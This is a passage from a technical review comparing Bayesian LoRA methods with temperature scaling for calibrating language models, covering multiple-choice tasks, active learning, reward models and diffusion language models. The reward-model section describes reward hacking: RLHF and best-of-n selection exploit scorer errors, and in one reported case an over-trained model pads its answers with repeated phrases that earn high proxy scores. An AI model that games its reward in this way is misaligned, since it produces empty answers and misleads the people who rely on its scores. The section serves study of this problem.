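Model size mattered more. On ARC-Challenge, BLoB had a much lower NLL than temperature scaling with the smallest model (0.90 against 1.06) and a slightly lower one with 8 billion weights (0.26 against 0.28). With 14 billion weights, temperature scaling had the lower NLL (0.22 against 0.26). The smallest model was less accurate on these questions without BLoB, which also raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 63.3%. Most of the Bayesian adapter papers tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so they could not have shown this reversal.

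High headroom alone wasn't enough for the Bayesian methods to help either. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the task with the second-largest gain in accuracy, BLoB and ScalaBL both had a slightly higher NLL than plain fine-tuning. With 10,000 training examples, plain fine-tuning had an ECE of just 1.6%, so there was hardly any overconfidence left to remove.

On MathVerse, by contrast, Bayesian training raised accuracy from 51.3% with plain fine-tuning to 56.9% with BLoB and 58.4% with ScalaBL. These differences exceed the variation between training runs, and temperature scaling could not have produced them. The prior probably kept the adapter from memorising its 1,465 training questions. ScalaBL also had the lowest NLL, at 1.07, compared with 1.14 for temperature scaling and 4.76 for the plain model, but temperature scaling had a lower ECE than ScalaBL (9.7% against 15.3%).

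### What happens as the training set grows

Samplawski and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on four sizes of Winogrande and used the same test questions for each. The table gives NLL. The constant-confidence column was calculated for this report and shows the NLL when every answer has a confidence equal to the plain model's accuracy.

| Training questions | Plain | Constant confidence | Temperature | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
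|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.03 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With 10,234 questions, all the methods performed similarly. But temperature scaling had the lowest NLL on the two smallest sets, where Bayesian methods should have helped most.

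The main reason to distrust that result is the number of held-out labels it used. Winogrande has no standard validation set that suited the experiment, so the researchers fitted the temperature on 30,164 other questions, almost 190 times the number in the smallest training set. A developer with that many labelled questions would do much better to train on them, because plain fine-tuning on 10,234 questions already reached an NLL of 0.36.

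The results may also understate the benefit of temperature scaling. On the largest training set, it raised the NLL for all five model sizes, for example from 0.65 to 0.69 with 1.7 billion weights. Setting T = 1 would have left the logits unchanged, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase with 30,164 labels. The held-out questions used to fit the temperature all came from the part of the extra-large training set that the smaller sets leave out. If they were easier than the test questions, the fitted temperature would have been too low. Better-matched questions might have improved the results of temperature scaling in every row.

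Which method does better also depends on the score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, coded as 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It penalises confident mistakes less than NLL does. With 160 training questions, BLoB had a worse NLL than temperature scaling but a better Brier score (0.39 against 0.41) and higher accuracy (73.9% against 71.7%). BLoB therefore gave better probabilities on most questions but made some very confident mistakes. The result on small training sets also varied with the model. On a model with 4 billion weights, Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than temperature scaling with 160 training questions, and BLoB did with 640.

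The row for 2,558 questions is the best evidence for the Bayesian methods. Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL all beat constant confidence, so their confidences carried useful information about which answers were right. Temperature scaling did not beat constant confidence. When questions have two options, it can't improve the plain adapter's ranking of its answers by confidence, and that adapter had an NLL of 1.42.

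### Questions from other subjects

Supporters of Bayesian methods expect them to beat temperature scaling when the questions change. *Bayesian-LoRA* argues that corrections applied after training often become less effective under such a shift. A temperature fitted to school science questions stays the same for questions about law, while models sampled from a distribution over weights might disagree more on them.

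When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA with λ chosen using the model evidence lowered the ECE on law and other unfamiliar MMLU subjects, and on the two ARC sets, whose questions are more like those in OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE fell from 22.2% to 8.8%. But the NLL on law was still 1.74, worse than the 1.39 from giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

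Those results don't include temperature scaling, but an appendix to the paper reports results for it using the models from the split-data experiment. "Last layer" and "all layers" are the two versions of Laplace-LoRA.

| Questions | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature | ECE, last layer | ECE, all layers | NLL, temperature | NLL, last layer | NLL, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
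| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Law | 28.4 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Health | 23.2 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

The all-layer version was better calibrated than temperature scaling on ARC, computer science and engineering, about equal on health, and slightly worse on law. But it was already 3.7 points ahead on familiar questions, and its lead was about the same on ARC and smaller on every MMLU subject. There is therefore little sign that it responded to unfamiliarity. Being less confident in general would explain the results just as well.

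The last-layer version's lead over temperature scaling did grow, from 1.8 points on OpenBookQA to 7.0 on law. This is surprising because the full method found little uncertainty in that layer. It is also weak evidence, because temperature scaling's ECE varied by about 5 or 6 points between runs on the MMLU subjects.

Samplawski and colleagues ran a similar test with more models, again training on OpenBookQA but testing on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL in 11 of 15 comparisons on the three larger models, but in only 2 of 10 on the two smaller ones, where BLoB and ScalaBL usually did best.

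With Qwen3-8B, temperature scaling and BLoB both had an ECE of 3.3% on OpenBookQA, while Laplace-LoRA had 7.1%. Across the five new subjects, the average ECE was 11.4% with Laplace-LoRA, 12.6% with temperature scaling and 14.9% with BLoB. All three methods were less well calibrated on the new subjects, and the results with larger models give no general reason to prefer a Bayesian adapter.

### A shift that a temperature misses

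Temperature scaling can fail completely, as another experiment by Samplawski and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate logical formulas, then tested it on the same kind of problem presented as circuits. Accuracy fell from 84.8% on formulas to 62.5% on circuits, and the plain model's ECE rose from 3.1% to 12.6%.

Temperature scaling barely changed this, with an ECE of 12.3% on the circuits. The model was already well calibrated on formulas, so the fitted temperature had little to correct there. On the circuits, BLoB had an ECE of 7.9% and the training-free method 3.3%. Both were about as accurate as the plain model or slightly less so. But the training-free method was less well calibrated on the familiar formulas, where its ECE was 6.9% and BLoB's was 2.8%. In this case BLoB was better calibrated than temperature scaling on both kinds of problem, though only slightly on the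 formulas.

In the MMLU tests, by contrast, the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA is overconfident even on familiar questions, so the temperature that corrects this also helps on new subjects. If a model is well calibrated on familiar inputs and becomes miscalibrated only after a shift, a temperature fitted on held-out familiar data will stay close to 1 and won't correct the problem.

The researchers also tested the methods on shifted images by adding noise to the medical scans in SLAKE. Accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method. At the highest noise level, the plain model stayed confident on the questions it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. But this test can't show whether a method detected the noise, because the researchers measured uncertainty only on wrong answers, and a high temperature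 raises uncertainty on every answer.

### Letting the temperature vary

An adaptive temperature is an obvious compromise. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, for example, uses a small network to choose a temperature for each input. A developer could combine this with an ordinary adapter and still run the large model only once per question.

But the small network has many more parameters to fit than a single temperature, so it needs more labels and is less appealing for small datasets. It also isn't guaranteed to produce a suitable temperature for unfamiliar questions.

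A fair test of an adaptive temperature would therefore compare it with a single temperature on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Yang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues tested temperature scaling only with a single temperature, so their results don't show whether a good adaptive temperature would match the Bayesian methods where a single temperature falls short.

### The cost of each answer

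In Samplawski and colleagues' tests, the methods that run the model ten times per question were all much slower than temperature scaling, and none was significantly faster than the others. They used about as much peak memory as a single adapter, because the runs took place one after another.

Laplace-LoRA doesn't need repeated runs, but it was slower than a plain adapter, and its memory use at prediction time rose steeply with model size.

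A typical training run took 5 to 20 minutes, depending on the method, model and dataset. For a model that will answer millions of questions, a slightly longer training run matters much less than a tenfold increase in the compute needed for each prediction.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature. They consider BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method the most promising Bayesian options, but their results make the training-free method hard to recommend for small datasets. On small Winogrande with Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ECE only from 22.7% to 19.9%, and its NLL was 1.87, compared with 0.58 for temperature scaling. We would expect this from the method's fixed tolerance when an adapter has memorised its training set.

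### Choosing which examples to label

A distribution over weights is useful for active learning as well as calibration. In active learning, a developer has many unlabelled examples and pays to label a few at a time, so it helps to choose the ones the model will learn most from.

Suppose a Bayesian adapter gives two questions an average probability of 0.5. On the first, every draw of the weights gives 0.5. On the second, half the draws give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The first question may simply be ambiguous, but the right answer to the second would show which sets of weights are wrong. A method called BALD measures this difference:

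score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The first question scores 0 and the second scores 0.37. A single adapter with a temperature would give both the same probability, 0.5.

Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA with Qwen3-VL-8B. They started with ten random labelled examples. In each round, they trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random examples from the unlabelled pool, and added the ten with the highest scores. The Bayesian methods scored examples with BALD, while plain fine-tuning and temperature scaling used the entropy of the prediction.

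All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the non-Bayesian ones. ScalaBL did especially well, and ensembles and the training-free method were also strong. BLoB did only about as well as dropout, although it had been clearly better on the standard calibration tests. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA did badly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

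This is the clearest advantage for Bayesian fine-tuning in the benchmark, but its source is uncertain because the Bayesian methods differed from the others in both how they chose examples and how they trained on them. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small random subspace acts as a useful constraint when data are scarce. An experiment could separate the two effects by training every method on the same sequence of examples, then training one method on the examples that each of the others chose.

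## Do the remedies help reward models and free-form generation?

Nearly all the tests so far used multiple-choice questions, where a model reads an input someone else wrote and picks from a short list. Two common uses, reward modelling and free-form generation, take models further from their training data. A reward model scores answers that a language model wrote, and selection or training then favours the highest-scoring answers. A model that writes a long answer reads its own earlier words as input, including its mistakes.

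### How picking the highest score finds the scorer's errors

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. It gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In RLHF, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

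An answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer erred in its favour, and picking the highest-scoring answer selects for both. If the errors were Gaussian with the same spread for every answer, choosing from more answers would still improve the result, though by less than the increase in score. Choosing from more answers becomes risky when the scorer makes unusually large errors on some of them.

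Suppose ordinary answers have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. One answer in 100 is off-topic, with a quality of −1. The scorer's training data included few such answers, so its errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. A sample of ten answers usually includes no off-topic ones. But a sample of 10,000 includes about 100, and the highest-scoring of these scores about 6.5. The highest-scoring ordinary answer has a quality of about 3.4 but scores only about 4.3, so picking the top score from the larger sample usually selects an off-topic answer instead.

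Temperature scaling can't help a reward model choose a better answer, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the same answer on top. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by T. A method that estimates a separate uncertainty for each answer could change which answer ranks first.

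### Subtracting the variance

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model. The preference formula is a two-class classifier whose logit is the gap between two scores, so the method needs little change. After ordinary training, it puts a Gaussian over the adapter weights, which gives each score a variance Λ(x, y). The developer then ranks answers by one of two penalised scores:

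r(x, y) − k·Λ(x, y) or r(x, y) − k·√Λ(x, y)

Suppose the variances in the example match the true spread of the errors, which is 9 for off-topic answers and 0.25 for ordinary ones. With k = 0.5, the first formula lowers the off-topic answer's score from 6.5 to 2.0 and the ordinary answer's from 4.3 to 4.2, so the ordinary answer now scores higher.

The two penalties behave differently because preference data give information only about differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, so that offset remains uncertain. Suppose this uncertainty adds 100 to every variance. The variance penalty then grows by the same amount for every answer, which doesn't affect the ranking. But the gap between the two standard deviations shrinks from 2.5 to 0.4, so the standard deviation penalty loses most of its effect. This may be why Yang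 and colleagues found a slight advantage for the variance penalty, although they are cautious about the difference.

Their scorer was a Pythia model with 70 million weights. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-weight reward model trained on human preferences served as the "gold" standard, labelling the scorer's training pairs and evaluating the chosen answers.

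With the plain scorer, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and then fell as n increased. The variance penalty reduced this decline. An ensemble of separately trained scorers also did much better than one plain scorer, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved the ensemble further. The researchers report these results as curves, without numbers for the size of the gains.

They also show how badly RLHF can go wrong without such a penalty. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model repeated phrases about ensuring integrity and quality. The scorer gave this answer 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9. The paper's conclusion states that Laplace-LoRA also helps in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-n. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a simple penalty on length or repetition, which might have caught this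 answer.

### Errors that every scorer shares

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had used a similar design, with reward models of 44 million weights. Ranking answers by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, prevented any decline in best-of-n. Ranking by the average alone failed to prevent a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods prevented a decline only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

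These experiments use a reward model as the gold standard, so they can't reveal errors that it shares with the scorers. If the gold model and the scorers all give a high score to an empty but confident answer, it counts as a good answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human preferences instead and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

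That disagreement made ensembles useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-weight scorer beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score seldom worked much better than using the average alone.

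Some failures persisted even with the best ensembles. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. When the model was trained to write better summaries, they doubled in length; when it was trained for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

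Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a weakness also known from small classifiers. Ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between classes, but far from the data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend methods that account for distance from the preference data. A Gaussian-process head is one candidate, but they did not test one.

Laplace-LoRA probably shares the problem because all its draws use the same frozen pretrained weights. In that respect it is more like the weaker ensemble, whose members differ only in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work in which ensembles of LoRA adapters did about as well as ensembles of full models in best-of-n, while ensembles of last layers helped only a little.

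Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among scorers can't reveal an error they all share. If five scorers all rate a long answer 1 point too high, their scores are the same as if the answer were 1 point better and they had rated it correctly, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the error requires checking the answers in another way.

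They also work out how little correlated scorers add. If J scorers have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ²·(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each has variance σ², averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.5σ². In one test, four scorers were about as effective as 1.5 independent ones. Under a condition that rules out heavy-tailed errors, the expected overstatement from choosing among K answers is at most √(2v·log K), where v is essentially the variance of the averaged error, plus a constant offset for the prompt.

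One experiment compared ways of combining five scorers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions. Selecting answers by their average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions. With an uncertainty penalty, the figure was 10.8%, or one more question. A perfect scorer would have reached about 37%. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

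More recent attempts haven't solved the problem of shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators made the reward smoother than training against one, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on GSM8K fell. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites the Laplace work as a motivation but instead infers a distribution over rewards from a few example preferences. This distribution can represent uncertainty about what a user wants, but an outside check is still needed.

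### Confidence in a token and confidence in an answer

If a model writes 200 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the whole text has a probability of 0.13, and the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.99. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right. The text's probability can be far too low, because the model may give much of the remaining probability to other wordings of the same answer. The geometric mean can be far too high, since each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, including any mistakes in them. For example, a model that miscalculates 17 × 6 as 112 may copy 112 through the rest of the solution with near certainty.

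A simple alternative is to sample several answers from the same model and use the share that agree as the confidence, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Sampling from an adapter posterior also draws a different adapter for each answer, which can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up in samples from a single model. For example, the trained adapter might answer 42 every time, while other adapters that fit the training data almost as well answer 54.

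Each sampled adapter should generate a complete answer, because averaging the adapters' probabilities at every token can produce answers that none of them would generate. Suppose two adapters are equally plausible, and one always generates "red square" while the other generates "blue circle". Suppose also that each would generate its usual shape after either color. Averaging their probabilities for complete answers gives each phrase a probability of one half, but averaging at every token produces "red circle" a quarter of the time.

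Sampling answers from one ordinary model needs no special training, so it is the natural baseline for any Bayesian method that generates text. Neither *Bayesian-LoRA* nor the work on diffusion language models includes this baseline.

### Bayesian-LoRA on mathematics

*Bayesian-LoRA*, which controls the adapter through small random matrices, includes tests of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each token.

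| Method | NLL, 14B | ECE, 14B | Accuracy, 14B | NLL, 30B | ECE, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2 | 49.8 | 1.10 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.96 | 10.7 | 49.9 | 1.02 | 8.9 | 61.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1 | 49.8 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 61.8 |
| BLoB | 1.21 | 8.4 | 47.2 | 0.99 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 5.8 | 51.1 | 0.72 | 6.3 | 61.9 |

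Bayesian-LoRA did best on every measure, and temperature scaling barely helped. But the NLL and ECE describe the model's predictions over its chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer. They don't show whether the model's confidence distinguishes right final answers from wrong ones.

The NLL gap between Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling is also surprisingly large on the 14-billion-weight model, at 1.15. On multiple-choice questions with the same held-out data, it never exceeded 0.05. Perhaps varying the uncertainty from token to token matters much more in long reasoning, or the temperature was a poor fit. If the plain model's NLL of 2.17 is an average per token, it corresponds to a typical probability of 11%, which is strangely low for a model that solves half the problems. The training set-ups also differed, since the plain adapters covered only the query and value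 matrices, while the listed settings for Bayesian-LoRA replace linear layers in general.

A smaller test used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition. Qwen3-14B solved 24 of them with plain LoRA and also 24 with Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the ECE from 11.3% to 5.3% and the NLL from 0.30 to 0.11. The test did not include temperature scaling, and 30 problems are too few for firm conclusions.

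There was less room to improve calibration on ordinary text. On encyclopedia articles from WikiText-2, the next-token ECE was 1.5% with plain LoRA, 1.5% with temperature scaling and 1.4% with Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA also had a lower NLL than plain LoRA (1.66 against 1.75).

### Laplace curvature in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, then predicts the remaining blanks again with those words in place. It never revises a word, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. Confidence therefore matters during generation as well as afterwards.

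*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, from October 2026, uses a Laplace approximation to choose which blanks to fill. Its method, BayesER, attaches untrained adapters with B set to zero, which leaves the released model unchanged. It uses training data only to measure the curvature. Because B is zero, the variance of A comes entirely from the prior. At each step, BayesER averages the predictions of ten draws and fills the blanks where the average has the lowest entropy.

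The main tests used Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion weights. The standard method fills every blank where the model's confidence passes a threshold. A second baseline ranks the blanks by entropy without Bayesian averaging. The researchers measure confidence in a whole output as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then compare it with whether the output solved the task. The table uses BayesER's best-calibrated setting for each task. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tasks, and Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target number.

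| Task | Accuracy: threshold, entropy, BayesER | ECE: threshold, entropy, BayesER | Brier score, BayesER | Brier score, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 57.6, 57.0, 56.7 | 29.2, 29.0, 16.3 | 0.256 | 0.245 |
| HumanEval | 54.9, 57.3, 55.1 | 30.9, 27.3, 20.2 | 0.278 | 0.247 |
| GSM8K | 76.2, 78.2, 76.9 | 10.0, 7.1, 6.5 | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| MATH500 | 42.4, 40.0, 43.5 | 45.5, 46.3, 42.7 | 0.432 | 0.246 |
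| Countdown | 18.9, 23.9, 27.8 | 66.5, 60.1, 25.7 | 0.228 | 0.201 |

BayesER had the lowest ECE of the three on every task in the table, by a wide margin on MBPP and Countdown. On GSM8K, plain entropy ranking gave most of the improvement in ECE and had higher accuracy than BayesER. When a related model designed molecules, the two methods had the same ECE, 35.4%, compared with 45.1% for the model's usual decoding.

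The last column shows the Brier score if every output had a confidence equal to BayesER's accuracy on that task. This constant would have scored better than BayesER on four of the five tasks. The geometric mean of token probabilities was therefore a poor measure of success even after Bayesian averaging, and much of the improvement in ECE could have come from lower confidence overall. The researchers did not compare BayesER with temperature scaling or any other correction of the final confidence fitted on held-out answers.

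Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the prior. On 128 MBPP problems, with uncertainty in four layers, it was 59% at a prior precision of 1,000 and 0% at 100. The best-calibrated setting used one uncertain layer on every task in the table except MATH500, where it used two. Using one layer was also faster, because the model can reuse its calculations from the earlier layers for all ten draws. HumanEval took 13 minutes with the threshold method, 17 to 22 with one uncertain layer and 29 to 53 with four.

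The gains were much smaller on LLaDA, another diffusion model, which has 8 billion weights. ECE on MBPP fell from 47.6% to 43.6%. On MATH500, ECE rose from 53.7% to 54.6% and accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.4%. Accuracy on Countdown also fell, from 35.1% to 28.8%.
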